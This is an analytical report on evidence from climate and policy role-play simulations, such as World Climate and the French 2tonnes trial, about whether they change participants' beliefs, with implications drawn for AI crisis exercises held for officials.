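# Evidence from climate and policy role-play simulations on changing participants' beliefs

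## Role-play simulations and what counts as a change of belief

In a role-play simulation, people take assigned roles and negotiate or make decisions in a realistic but invented situation. Teachers use these exercises to explain climate negotiations, towns use them to think about storms and floods, and some organisers now use them to put officials and executives through an emergency caused by advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Organisers of AI exercises usually hope to change what participants believe, so it matters whether officials who spend an afternoon on an AI emergency hold different beliefs a month later.

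Companies that build AI already run exercises of this kind. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other firms were privately gaming out what would follow a catastrophic AI event, and quoted an OpenAI spokesperson on the company's "preparedness exercises". In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the AI researcher Steven Adler describes an afternoon spent playing a rogue AI opposite a make-believe US president. But a change in how someone thinks could mean several things. A player might come away believing a disaster is more likely, feeling more worried without thinking it more likely, or knowing more about who would be involved in the decisions. If organisers don't decide beforehand which of these counts, they can interpret almost any survey result as success.

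Climate simulations are a good place to look for an answer because researchers have surveyed their players for years. The best-known example is World Climate, a mock United Nations negotiation that Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues (2018), in *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action*, evaluated across 39 sessions in eight countries. They argue for simulation because nobody can run controlled experiments on the climate, and because the climate responds so slowly that direct experience will come too late to help. Anyone preparing a government for its first AI disaster faces much the same problem. But many climate players are students, so how far the climate findings apply to AI crisis exercises depends partly on whether deputy ministers respond to a game as undergraduates do.

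### Overlapping names

*Serious game* is the broadest term. It goes back to a book by Clark Abt, whom Breuer and Bente (2010) quote in *Why so serious?* as describing games with "an explicit and carefully thought-out educational purpose". The term now covers any game built to teach, train or persuade, whether on a table, on a screen or face to face. Breuer and Bente would also count a board game made for fun if an instructor uses it to teach tactics. They add that the purpose need not be good, since a game full of extremist propaganda meets the formal definition.

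Role-play simulations are one kind of serious game. Rumore, Schenk and Susskind (2016), in *Role-play Simulations for Climate Change Adaptation Education and Engagement*, describe face-to-face mock decision-making in which the roles and the place are invented but the science and the institutions resemble real ones. One of their exercises takes place in Launton, a fictional New England beach town with a history of storm damage, stretched resources and no clear plan. The project team wrote the exercise for the real town of Wells, Maine, using climate projections for the area and interviews with local people about what divides them.

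A *policy exercise* has a different purpose. Toth (1988), in *Policy Exercises*, designed it to bring scientists and policymakers together on problems where no single authority decides and the evidence is scattered or incomplete. Company chiefs, senior advisers and interest groups form policy teams and propose measures, and a control team of experts works out the consequences. The policymakers get a synthesis of the science, and the scientists learn which questions they had neglected. So a policy exercise might succeed by changing a research programme, even if no policymaker's beliefs change. Toth adopts a rule from Garry Brewer, who first outlined the idea, that the outcomes "are not official decisions".

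Emergency planners mostly use the term *tabletop exercise*. The *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), the exercise doctrine of the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), describes this as a discussion of a scenario meant to build understanding, identify strengths and weaknesses, or "achieve changes in perceptions about plans, policies, or procedures". A tabletop can meet that last aim by convincing a police chief that the evacuation plan is poor, without changing her view of how likely a flood is. FEMA reserves the word *game* for exercises with clear rules, often with two or more teams, that explore the consequences of players' decisions.

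An *AI crisis exercise* is a tabletop exercise or wargame in which players respond to an invented emergency caused by advanced AI. The labels overlap in practice. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) call their rogue-AI session a tabletop exercise, but it is also a role-play simulation because the participants play senior US national security officials.

### How a session runs

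Most sessions follow the same order, whichever of these names they use. In a hypothetical session, twenty officials spend an afternoon responding to an AI-assisted attack that has stopped card payments across the country.

The organisers begin with a briefing on the situation and any technical background the players need, then give each player a role. In the exercises that Rumore and colleagues run, everyone reads the same general instructions, and each player also receives a confidential sheet about their character. For example, the central bank governor's sheet might describe a weakness in the payment system that the governor would rather not announce. The players then argue for a set time and may or may not agree on measures.

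The next step is feedback, in which the world of the game changes in response to what the players did. In Toth's design, the control team judges what the players' measures would have achieved, updates the state of the world and starts another round, with three to five rounds covering the whole period of the scenario. A computer model can help with this, as it does in World Climate. Simpler tabletop exercises have no feedback. FEMA's training page *Exercise Descriptions* describes a basic form, in which the group works through a list of problems in a fixed scenario. It also describes an advanced form, in which written messages or simulated phone calls keep changing the scenario and the players' decisions affect what happens next. Any belief a player forms from feedback is only as reliable as the judgment of the people who built the model, sat on the control team or wrote the messages.

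The session ends with a debriefing, a guided discussion in which players drop their roles, go over what happened and ask what it implies for their own town or ministry. This is the first good chance to find out what they actually think. During play, a player cast as governor may insist that a foreign state is behind an attack because her role sheet gives her reason to, so her words are evidence about the role rather than her own beliefs.

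### Five outcomes

Write-ups of these exercises often put every favourable answer under one heading, such as awareness or learning. At least five different outcomes can hide there:

- Knowledge is a grasp of facts that have a right answer.
- Belief is what a person takes to be true or likely, including how probable an event is and what would cause it.
- Affect is the feelings a subject arouses, such as urgency, worry or hope.
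- Support for a policy is what a person favours.
- Intention is what she says she will do, and action is what she then does.

Here are one invented official's answers before the payments exercise and straight after it, with a check on her conduct a month later.

| Outcome | Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Which body has the legal power to close the payment system? | Wrong | Right |
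| Belief | How likely is a national emergency caused by AI in the next five years? | 10% | 10% |
| Affect | How worried are you about one, from 1 to 5? | 2 | 4 |
| Support for a policy | Should ministers be able to order a data centre offline, from 1 (no) to 5 (yes)? | 4 | 2 |
| Intention | Will you ask for a review of your ministry's plan this month? | No | Yes |
| Action | Did she ask for one? | – | No |

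These results are consistent with one another. She learned who holds the legal power because another player had to use it. Her estimate of the odds did not change, and arguably it should not have, because the organisers stipulated the attack, which is no evidence that one is likely. But after she spent an afternoon imagining the consequences, the same 10% felt worse. Her support for shutdown powers fell because the player-minister used them and took two hospitals offline. She went home intending to ask for a review, but the budget round started before she did.

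Her colleagues could change in other ways. One raises his estimate from 10% to 25% after an engineer explains how such an attack would work, but he feels no more worried because he regards it as another ministry's job. Another comes to support the shutdown power because the discussion exposed a gap in the law, but her estimate and her level of worry stay the same. A third already thought the danger was serious, and she changes only her plans for Monday.

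Rooney-Varga and colleagues designed their survey around similar distinctions. To measure affect, they asked participants to place themselves between opposites such as hopeless and hopeful, or indifferent and engaged. They combined worry, alarm and anger into one score and put hope in a second, because the answers clustered separately. They scored intention separately, using questions about how likely participants were to cut their carbon footprint, talk about climate change with family and peers, or take political action. These answers are people's predictions of their own behavior, which the table above gives some reason to distrust.

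Knowledge and belief are not always easy to tell apart. Rooney-Varga and colleagues count recognition of the human role in climate change as knowledge. But someone who denies that role may know what climate scientists think, and then her answer is better described as a belief about cause. AI risk has far fewer settled answers than climate science, so a survey of players of AI simulations will mostly measure belief, even where its questions look like quiz questions.

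### Measuring a change

The cheapest method is a before-and-after design, which surveys the same people before and after the exercise, without a comparison group. Events between the two surveys can also change people's answers. If a real bank suffers an AI-assisted attack that week, officials may raise their estimates whether or not they played. Rooney-Varga and colleagues limited this problem by holding both surveys within a few minutes to several days of each session. However, when the gap is short, players can remember their first answers.

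A control group helps separate the effect of the exercise from that of outside events. It consists of comparable people who answer the survey without having done the exercise, such as officials on the waiting list for next month's session. Assigning places by lottery is the best way to make the two groups comparable. If the players' average estimate of the risk rises from 30% to 38% and the waiting list's rises from 30% to 35%, the exercise accounts for about three of the eight percentage points.

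An informative control group, which gets the same information as the players by text or talk but doesn't play the game, provides a harder test. If its average rises seven points, from 30% to 37%, and the players' average rises eight, the game has added one point to what a lecture would have done, which may not justify the time it takes.

Because surveys use different scales, researchers convert changes into an effect size: a difference in means divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers spread around their average. Rooney-Varga and colleagues use a form of Cohen's *d* for surveys of the same people before and after:

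$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{after}} - \bar{x}_{\text{before}}}{\sqrt{\left(s_{\text{before}}^2 + s_{\text{after}}^2\right)/2}}$$

The top line is the change in the average answer, and the bottom line is the pooled standard deviation, which combines the spread of the two sets of answers. The invented players' average rises from 30 to 38. Suppose the standard deviation is 20 before the exercise and 22 after. The squares are 400 and 484, their mean is 442, and the square root of that is about 21, so *d* is 8 divided by 21, or 0.38. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average answer after the exercise is higher than about 65% of the answers before it. Rooney-Varga and colleagues treat 0.3 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large, though the usual convention starts "small" at 0.2. Some studies report *g* instead, which is *d* reduced slightly to correct for small samples.

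The *d* of 0.38 depends on the spread of the answers as much as on the change. If the officials had nearly agreed both times, with a standard deviation of 8, the same eight-point rise would have produced a *d* of 1.0. The figure also doesn't show what caused the rise. It includes the five points that the waiting list gained without playing, and without them the effect is about 0.14. Twenty players is also a very small sample. If their first and second answers correlate at 0.5, the 95% confidence interval for the eight-point rise runs from about −2 to 18, so the data would be compatible with no change.

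Two other things can look like an effect of the game. Regression to the mean is the tendency of people with extreme first scores to score nearer the average the second time. An official who hurriedly wrote 1% before the game will probably write something higher next time, even without playing, so a larger shift among the most sceptical players proves little by itself. A demand effect is a change in answers that comes from guessing what the organisers want to hear, which is easy after an afternoon of simulated catastrophe. A control group with similar first scores accounts for regression to the mean. It does much less about demand effects, because people on the waiting list haven't played the game and so haven't had the same cues about what the organisers want to hear.

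Durability is how much of a change remains after weeks or months. The organiser who asks what officials will believe a month later can't find out from a survey at the end of the afternoon. Backfire is a change caused by the exercise in the opposite direction to the one the organisers intended. The official in the table turned against the shutdown power, which counts as backfire if the organisers hoped to win her support. If they wanted to find out whether the power was a good idea, the exercise may have succeeded.

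## What participants in the World Climate game report afterwards

In Climate Interactive's *World Climate Simulation Game*, the game's developers promise players "a compelling sense of urgency—and agency—to take action", an aim that researchers can check with a survey. Climate Interactive built the game with the MIT Sloan School of Management and the University of Massachusetts Lowell, and people from all three also carried out the main evaluation. Kapmeier, Jones and Sterman (2026), in *Designing for impact*, report that more than 472,000 people in 183 countries had used the game's climate model or a sister model by December 2025, including over 23,000 leaders in government, business and civil society.

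### From first pledges to debriefing

The *Facilitator's Guide* (Jones, Johnston and colleagues, 2018) recommends a three-hour session, with two hours for the negotiation and one for the debriefing. Before the players arrive, the facilitator arranges the room to show which countries are rich. Delegates from wealthy countries get tablecloths, flowers and snacks, while delegates from the poorest countries sit on the floor, usually even when the players are business people. The six blocs are the United States, the European Union, China, India, other developed countries and other developing countries. If the players come from many backgrounds, the facilitator gives them roles far from their own lives. At one business school, mostly Indian and Chinese students represented the United States, while North Americans and Europeans sat on the floor.

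The facilitator then puts on a jacket and plays the UN Secretary General, with instructions not to smile. She shows the delegates how far temperatures will rise without new policies and tells them to agree on a plan that keeps warming below 2°C above the pre-industrial level. Each bloc chooses the year its fossil-fuel emissions stop growing, the year they start to fall, and the percentage they fall each year after that. It also decides how much effort to put into protecting and planting forests, and how much money to pay into a UN climate fund or request from it. A delegate from each bloc defends its pledge in a two-minute speech.

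Next the facilitator enters the pledges into C-ROADS, a simplified climate model that uses differential equations to track the carbon that moves between air, land and ocean and the heat the Earth gains and loses. According to Rooney-Varga and colleagues, it closely reproduces the historical record since 1850 and the projections of much larger models, and it runs in about a second on a laptop. Delegates therefore see the result of a pledge while they are still arguing about it. Before each run, the facilitator asks everyone to write down the temperature they expect. In an example from Jones and colleagues, the blocs' combined pledges reduce warming in 2100 from 4.9°C to 3.7°C, which is still far from the goal.

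In the experience of Rooney-Varga and colleagues, the first round always falls short. The pledges often resemble the real ones that countries made under the Paris Agreement, and lead to about 3.3°C. Many players are surprised, because they assume that if emissions stop rising, the amount of carbon dioxide in the air will stop rising too. The facilitator corrects this with a picture of a bathtub. Emissions are the water coming in from the tap, and the carbon dioxide that plants, soils and oceans absorb is the water going down the drain. If *C* is the amount in the atmosphere, *E* is emissions and *R* is net removals, then

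$$\frac{dC}{dt} = E - R$$

Emissions of carbon dioxide are about twice as large as removals. If the world held emissions steady, about half of the carbon dioxide emitted each year would at first stay in the air, and the level would keep rising until emissions fell to match removals.

The facilitator may throw a blue tarpaulin over the delegates on the floor to represent the rising sea. Then the blocs negotiate again. Most three-hour sessions have two or three rounds, and some groups never get below 3.5°C. Jones and colleagues encourage facilitators to keep taking suggestions from these groups after the role-play until the model shows 2°C, so that the players at least see what success would require.

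C-ROADS converts pledges into temperatures and sea levels, but not into costs. When a delegate asks about costs, the facilitator is supposed to acknowledge the request diplomatically and move on, leaving the subject for the debriefing. This design is likely to affect what players say afterwards, because they could come away with a clear idea of what emissions do but only a vague one of what it would take to cut them.

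In the debriefing, the facilitator changes into informal clothes, mixes up the blocs and asks people how they felt. She compares the game with the real negotiations and goes over the bathtub analogy again. Then she asks what gives the players hope and what part they might play themselves. Jones and colleagues supply slides of encouraging trends and suggest reminding people that "hope is a choice, not an assessment". Facilitators hand out the second survey as this discussion finishes. Players who fill it in on the spot are answering questions about hope and their intention to act just after a conversation meant to encourage both, which probably has some influence on their answers.

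### The gains between the two surveys

Rooney-Varga and colleagues evaluated 39 sessions held between September 2015 and October 2017. The team reported that the 2,042 participants came from eight countries, but its list of sessions includes nine. Participants included schoolchildren, undergraduates, teachers, members of a Massachusetts garden club federation and two large groups of executive MBA students at MIT. None of the sessions was specifically for serving government officials. Members of the project team ran 29 of the sessions.

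The analysis covers 858 people, the 42% of participants who hadn't played before, answered at least 80% of the questions in both surveys, and gave answers that the researchers could match across the two. There was no control group. All scores run from 0 to 1.

| Score | Before | After | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Impacts of climate change | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.35 |
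| The bathtub problem | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Intention to act | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.28 |
| Human causes | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.27 |
| Hope | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.20 |

Each of these gains is very unlikely to be due to chance, but most are small. The urgency score averages answers to six questions about feelings such as worry, alarm and anger. If each question has a five-point scale, a gain of 0.05 is about the same as every participant moving up one point on one question and answering the other five as before.

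The effect sizes are also a poor guide to which change was largest. The human-causes score, which is the share of people who answered correctly, rose by 11 percentage points. The impacts score rose by only about 0.04 but has the higher *d*, because most people already scored close to the maximum and so their scores varied little.

The bathtub result is the most convincing of the six. Participants might tick "very worried" to please the facilitator, but wanting to please won't help them work out what happens to carbon dioxide when emissions level off. The share who answered correctly rose from a third to a half. Some of them may have done better because they were seeing the question for the second time, and half still got it wrong soon after a session in which the bathtub is a central lesson.

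Rooney-Varga and colleagues also report that the game increased the motivation of 81% of respondents to address climate change. This figure comes from one question in the second survey, which asked people how the game had affected them. Forty percent said their motivation had increased a lot and 41% said a little. (The team also gives a figure of 95%, which includes the 14% whose motivation "stayed high" and so didn't increase.) There are no earlier answers to compare these with, so participants had to judge for themselves both how much they had changed and whether the game was the reason, which people aren't very good at. The intention score, which does compare two answers from the same person, rose by 0.04. The two results are compatible, since about half of the 81% reported only a small change, but readers who see only the 81% figure will probably imagine a bigger effect.

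The missing participants are a more serious problem. Three-quarters of the players filled in the first survey and 62% the second. In a session with 200 participants in Miami, only 12% provided usable answers. Rooney-Varga and colleagues checked for bias. When they left out the sessions with the fewest usable answers, the relationships among the gains hardly changed. People who completed both surveys had started with about the same urgency and hope as people who completed only the first, although they were better educated and already more inclined to act. These checks can't show how the missing people reacted to the game, because nobody has their answers from afterwards. A teenager who found the game boring, for example, had good reason to skip the second survey. If the missing 58% didn't change, the average gain in urgency across everyone who played was about 0.02, a *d* of roughly 0.16.

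Self-selection seems less of a concern, because about 44% of participants had to play as part of a course or programme unrelated to climate change, and their scores rose about as much as those of people who chose to attend.

### Those who began least concerned

The published results look much stronger for participants who arrive unconcerned, the group an organiser would probably care most about. Rooney-Varga and colleagues divided participants into thirds by their initial scores. Urgency rose in the lowest third (*d* = 0.86, more than twice the figure for the whole sample) but not in the highest. They attribute this difference to a ceiling effect, meaning that people who start near the top of a scale have little room to move up. They conclude that the simulation was effective for participants who began with relatively little knowledge or engagement.

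Regression to the mean would produce the same pattern. How far low scorers drift back towards the average depends on the correlation *r* between first and second scores, which follows from the published figures for urgency. In a test that compares the same people twice, *t* is the average change divided by its standard error, so the standard deviation of the individual changes is

$$s_{\text{change}} = \frac{0.05 \times \sqrt{858}}{13.85} \approx 0.106$$

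That standard deviation is linked to the correlation by

$$s_{\text{change}}^2 = s_{\text{before}}^2 + s_{\text{after}}^2 - 2r\,s_{\text{before}}\,s_{\text{after}}$$

Both surveys had a standard deviation of 0.13, which makes *r* about 0.67. So people who start below the average will, as a group, be only about two-thirds as far below it on the second survey.

The lowest third started at 0.59, which is 0.15 below the average of 0.74. If two-thirds of that gap remained, the group would end 0.10 below the second survey's average of 0.79, at about 0.69, and it did end at 0.69. Half of the expected rise of 0.10 is the 0.05 gain that the whole sample made, and the other half is drift towards the average.

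The same calculation works for hope and intention, with an adjustment for the different spreads in the two surveys:

$$\text{expected after} = \bar{x}_{\text{after}} + r\,\frac{s_{\text{after}}}{s_{\text{before}}}\left(x_{\text{before}} - \bar{x}_{\text{before}}\right)$$

| Score | Group | Before | Expected after | Reported after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | Lowest third | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
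| Urgency | Highest third | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Hope | Lowest third | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Hope | Highest third | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Intention to act | Lowest third | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Intention to act | Highest third | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The expected scores, calculated only from whole-sample figures, are all within 0.02 of the reported scores. The results for hope also suggest that a ceiling effect is not the full explanation. The most hopeful third started with an average of 0.78, well below the maximum, and that average fell slightly.

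The *d* of 0.86 exaggerates the change for a second reason. Researchers selected this group for having similar scores, so its spread was smaller than the whole sample's (0.10 instead of 0.13), which inflates *d*. Dividing the same rise of 0.10 by the whole sample's spread would give a *d* of about 0.77.

The game may still have raised the scores of unconcerned participants more than those of others. The correlation of 0.67 comes from people who had all played. If the game raised low scores more, it would have pulled everyone's scores closer together and lowered the correlation, and the calculation would fit just as well. Only a control group could separate the game's effect from the rise that would have happened without it. If the control group's average didn't change and its members' two scores also correlated at 0.67, the lowest third would have risen by 0.05 without the game, so the game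 could account for at most the other 0.05. If the control group's scores correlated at 0.90, the lowest third would have risen by only 0.015 without the game, leaving 0.085. The published data are consistent with either case.

### Players who oppose regulation

In the United States, people who favour free markets are more likely to reject climate science. Rooney-Varga and colleagues asked American participants how far they favoured government regulation of the free market, and compared those for and against it. John Sterman, who helped develop and evaluate the game, told MIT Sloan that the team hadn't expected such a large impact on people who don't support government action, because previous research suggested that more information drives the two sides further apart.

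The table's last column gives the probability (*p*) of finding a gap at least as large as the one after the game if the two groups didn't really differ.

| Score | For, before | Against, before | For, after | Against, after | *p* for the gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.004 |
| Human causes | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.018 |
| Impacts | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.019 |
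| The bathtub problem | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.013 |
| Hope | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.001 |
| Intention to act | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.171 |

Opponents of regulation clearly felt more urgency afterwards (*d* = 0.50). The article's text reports 0.62, but the means and standard deviations in its tables give 0.50. Regression to the mean is a much weaker explanation here than it was for the lowest third. The researchers selected this group by its views on markets, not its urgency scores, so there is no particular reason to think its members had scored unusually low on urgency that day.

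However, Rooney-Varga and colleagues also report that after the game the two groups showed no statistically significant differences in causes, impacts, the bathtub problem, urgency or intention. This result depends on an unusually strict threshold for significance. They ran 104 tests, and at the usual threshold of 0.05, about five would come out positive by chance even if nothing had changed. To prevent this, they divided 0.05 by 104 and counted a result only if *p* was below 0.00048. That correction is sensible when claiming to have found a difference, but it makes it easier to claim that a difference has gone, because even quite solid gaps fail to qualify. By the usual threshold, five of the six gaps in the table, all except intention, were still significant after the game.

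Rounding also exaggerates how much the urgency gap closed. The gap appears to halve, from 0.06 to 0.03, but the test statistics, spreads and group sizes imply that it shrank by roughly a third, from about 0.058 to 0.038. In their regressions, Rooney-Varga and colleagues found no association between views on regulation and the size of a person's gain. The evidence therefore suggests that opponents gained about as much as supporters, but not that they caught up.

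Before the game, 65% of these opponents of regulation already accepted that humans cause climate change. *Building consensus for ambitious climate action through the World Climate Simulation*, a set of conference slides by Rooney-Varga, Rath and colleagues on later work, cites a 2018 estimate that only 35% of Republican voters thought global warming was mostly due to human activity. The questions may have differed in wording, but the 30-point gap suggests that most players who opposed regulation were not typical Republican voters, let alone committed sceptics.

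Later work measured politics more carefully. In *Building Consensus for Ambitious Climate Action through the World Climate Simulation*, Rooney-Varga, Hensel and colleagues (2021) analysed surveys from 2,080 participants in the United States. They compared people with individualist-hierarchical values, who favour personal freedom, competition and a clear social order, to people with communitarian-egalitarian values, who put more weight on interdependence and equality. The individualist-hierarchs started with less knowledge, urgency and intention to act, and gained significantly more than the other group on each, particularly urgency. This strengthens the case that the game also works on people who don't already lean towards climate action, although this study had no control group either.

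More surprisingly, participants' values also appeared to change. Those who began on the individualist-hierarchical side shifted towards the communitarian-egalitarian side, with an effect size of 0.3. Regression to the mean could again explain this shift, because the researchers selected these people by their first score on the same values measure. But regression to the mean alone should have moved both groups towards the middle, and the communitarian-egalitarians showed no significant shift, which is some evidence of a real effect.

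The numbers of people who changed sides are less impressive. In the slides, 109 of the 529 participants who started as individualist-hierarchs finished as communitarian-egalitarians, and 88 of the 572 who started as communitarian-egalitarians moved the other way, a net shift of 21 people out of 1,101. If moves in either direction were equally likely, an imbalance at least that large would occur by chance more than one time in eight. Three hours of working towards a collective agreement may also leave people in a cooperative mood, which their answers to a questionnaire about their values then reflect.

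### Interviews with the players who changed most

Participants' comments give a better idea than surveys of what the change was like for them. In the comments that Rooney-Varga and colleagues collected for the 2018 evaluation, one undergraduate wrote, "I was surprised how angry I became", and a high school student in Miami was "alarmed but hopeful".

Hensel, Bryan and colleagues (2023), in *Participatory approaches enhance a sense of urgency and collective efficacy*, followed this up by interviewing students who had played World Climate in 2019 through programmes for high school and college students from disadvantaged backgrounds. They invited the 39 participants whose sense of urgency had risen most, and interviewed 12. The interviews took place between two weeks and nine months after the game, according to UMass Lowell's *How participatory simulation motivates climate action* (2022). Most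 or all of the students said they had become more concerned about climate change and more confident that a group could do something about it. They also said they had acted on this since, for example by urging other people to take climate action. They credited the discussions with other players, and said C-ROADS had helped them understand the problem.

The interviews help explain how the game might persuade someone, but they can't show how often it does. Hensel and colleagues chose the people with the largest gains, and more than two-thirds of those they invited don't appear in the interviews. Some of the 39 would have been on the list partly because they answered low on the first survey or high on the second for reasons that had little to do with the game. It is also awkward for a student to tell an interviewer from the project, months later, that World Climate did little for her.

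## Whether the simulation caused the change, and whether a talk would do as well

Players of World Climate reported slightly more urgency and hope after the game, but without a control group nobody can say how much of that change the game caused. Even if that were known, an organiser couldn't tell whether the game was worth running, because a short briefing might have done as well. Few studies compare a game with a talk, and reviews sometimes describe a comparison with no activity as if it were a comparison with a talk.

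### A randomised trial in French universities

*Educational policies can strengthen climate coalitions* (Bradley, Chazottes and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a climate simulation can cause a change. It evaluated 2tonnes, a three-hour workshop, in France. More than 38,000 students took the workshop in 2024. Its name refers to the two tonnes of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in other gases, that the average person could emit each year if the world is to meet the Paris Agreement's goals.

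In the week before the workshop, students calculate their own carbon footprints with an online tool. A facilitator opens the session with a 30-to-40-minute lesson, including quiz questions, on which activities pollute most. The group then plays eight rounds of a game that moves towards 2050 as the climate worsens. In some rounds, each player privately chooses changes to their own life, tries to influence people they know or takes political action. In others, the whole group acts as the government and debates which policies to adopt. Players have a limited budget for their choices, and after each round a model shows them how far their footprints have fallen. In the debriefing, the facilitator asks everyone to name one thing they will do from now on.

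2tonnes is a simulation game with collective policy rounds, but students play as themselves, and most use their own carbon footprints. They don't receive confidential role sheets or negotiate on behalf of an assigned country. The workshop resembles World Climate in its length, subject and use of a model, but a trial of it can't show what playing someone else adds.

The workshop was compulsory at the ten universities in the trial, so Bradley and colleagues couldn't withhold it from anyone. Instead they randomised the time of the survey. Students in 82 workshops (943 people) answered immediately before the session, and students in another 85 (902 people) answered immediately after it. The researchers had published their hypotheses and analysis plan before the academic year started, which made it harder to search for favourable results afterwards.

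This comparison works because only chance decided which groups answered before the workshop and which answered after. A heatwave or an election that made students keener on climate policy would have done so in both sets of workshops. Each student answered only once that day, so nobody could do better by remembering the questions. Regression to the mean could explain much of the rise among World Climate's least concerned players, but it can't produce this result, because the researchers didn't select people with low scores and then track how those scores changed. The remaining systematic difference is that one set of students had just been through the workshop.

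Students' support for each of three policies was about 7 percentage points higher after the workshop. It rose from 34% to 41% for a tax that would double the price of beef, from 55% to 62% for a ban on flights to places within six hours by train or bus, and from 36% to 43% for a university canteen without meat. The published *p* values imply a margin of error of four to five points either way, so the true effect on each policy could be as small as 2 points or as large as 11.

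The effect size was *g* = 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.23), which is below the usual threshold for a small effect. If opinions follow a bell curve, the average student after the workshop was more favourable than about 56% of students before it. That difference may still matter in a close vote, but a facilitator would struggle to notice it.

Of the students due to take the survey after the workshop, 22% are missing, compared with 16% of those due to take it before, so the two groups weren't perfectly matched. The difference is probably because some students left at the end of a long session without filling in the form. If those students disliked the workshop, the remaining answers overstate its effect. But if the extra six in every hundred had stayed and all had opposed the beef tax, support after the workshop would still have been about 38%, 4 points above the control group. Bradley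 and colleagues ran a more formal check of the same kind, and their main conclusions held.

### What randomising the survey can't rule out

Demand effects, where participants give the answers they think are expected, could still explain part of the gain. Only the students who answered afterwards had spent three hours looking for ways to cut emissions and had just named something they would do themselves. Bradley and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the results, even though the students knew their answers were confidential.

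Some of the other answers make it less likely that students were just being agreeable. The share of correct answers to two questions about the average French carbon footprint rose by about 22 percentage points, and wanting to please wouldn't help students answer those correctly. Students didn't rank climate change any higher among political issues, and they promised no more of a possible lottery prize to a climate charity than the control group did. They also became slightly more likely to say that the government was doing enough about climate change. Students trying to please a facilitator would probably have answered these three questions differently. A general wish to look green therefore doesn't fit the results very well. A narrower demand effect, limited to the kinds of policy that players had just been choosing in the game, would fit them better.

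Splitting the survey would suit an AI exercise that every official in a department has to attend, but it takes a lot of people. A before-and-after survey compares each person with herself, which removes most of the differences between people. When separate groups answer, those differences remain. If *N* people take part, the spread of opinion is σ, and a person's two answers correlate at *r*, the variances of the estimated change are

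$$\text{before-and-after: } \frac{2\sigma^2(1-r)}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{split survey: } \frac{4\sigma^2}{N}$$

The split survey therefore needs 2/(1 − *r*) times as many people for the same precision. The World Climate figures imply a correlation of 0.67 for urgency, which means about six times as many people. Bradley and colleagues calculated that they needed between 1,544 and 1,702 students for an 80% chance of detecting the effects they were looking for. An organiser who surveyed ten officials before a single session and ten after it could reliably detect only a very large effect, of about 1.3 standard deviations. To detect smaller effects reliably, she would have to combine the results of many sessions.

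### Which students responded

Students who felt closest to a centre-right or right-wing party seemed to respond less than the others. The difference was statistically significant only for the meat-free canteen, where the effect on support was 11 points smaller among students on the right (*p* = 0.04). That gap is bigger than the average effect. If a quarter of the students were on the right, support would have risen by nearly 10 points among the others and stayed flat or fallen slightly on the right. Students who had taken part in climate activism responded more strongly than those who hadn't, and the effect on their support for the flight ban was 9 points larger (*p* = 0.03).

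Bradley and colleagues had expected the workshop to have less effect on students who ate more meat or flew more, and so would pay more under the policies, and on students who thought French institutions were corrupt. They found neither pattern. The effect on support for the beef tax was 7 points larger among the distrustful students, though this could be chance (*p* = 0.07). The workshop's effect didn't differ significantly between men and women, or between students from richer and poorer families.

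These comparisons are too imprecise to support strong conclusions. The trial could reliably detect only subgroup differences of at least 9 or 10 points, which is more than the average effect. If the workshop had raised support by 11 points in half the students and by 3 points in the rest, the researchers would quite likely have missed the difference. The two significant results are also weak evidence. Six characteristics and three policies allow up to 18 comparisons, and about one in 20 would pass the usual test by chance, so two is not many more than chance would produce. Bradley and colleagues describe the whole subgroup analysis as exploratory.

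With that caution, the result for right-leaning participants differs from what the World Climate team reported. In that team's surveys, Americans who opposed regulation gained about as much urgency as those who supported it, and people with individualist and hierarchical values gained more than others. Both findings may be right, because a conservative student can easily become more worried about the climate and still not want the university to take meat off the menu. Likewise, an official could leave an AI exercise more alarmed about AI but no more supportive of giving ministers the power to shut down data centres.

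French students are also easier to persuade than most audiences. In the control group, 34% already supported the beef tax, compared with 29% of the French public, and the average student was 20 years old. Bradley and colleagues suggest that their estimates may be an upper bound on the workshop's effect elsewhere.

### The same information on slides

The trial measured the effect of the whole three-hour session, including the opening lesson, so it can't show whether the students needed the game. Perhaps they would have reached the same opinions in a one-hour session where the facilitator only taught the lesson and answered questions.

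Bradley and colleagues offer an indirect comparison. Most attempts to shift climate opinion by giving people information, or by telling them what others think, produce effects of between 0.02 and 0.10, so the workshop's 0.16 compares well. But researchers have mostly tested climate education in laboratories and surveys, and reading a message in a survey is hard to compare with spending three hours with a trained facilitator. Bradley and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of many others, which found that telling people a policy works raises support for it by an average of four percentage points. The workshop's gain of seven points is larger, but a message costs far less to deliver than a workshop.

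A fair test needs a control group that gets the same information without playing, and researchers rarely include one. *Measuring Effectiveness of Persuasive Games Using an Informative Control Condition* (Soekarjo and van Oostendorp, 2015) found 60 games designed to change players' attitudes or behaviour. For 45 of them, nobody had published a test of whether the game worked. Among studies of the other 15, only six measured attitudes directly, and most of those reported that attitudes became more favourable after play.

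Eight of the 15 studies had a control group, but in seven of these the control group only filled in the questionnaires. In the eighth, Lavender's study of a game called *Homelessness: It's No Game*, a third group read a story with similar content. Neither the players nor the readers changed their attitudes to homeless people significantly. The players did become more sympathetic than the readers, so the game may have been better than the story at changing feelings, though not attitudes.

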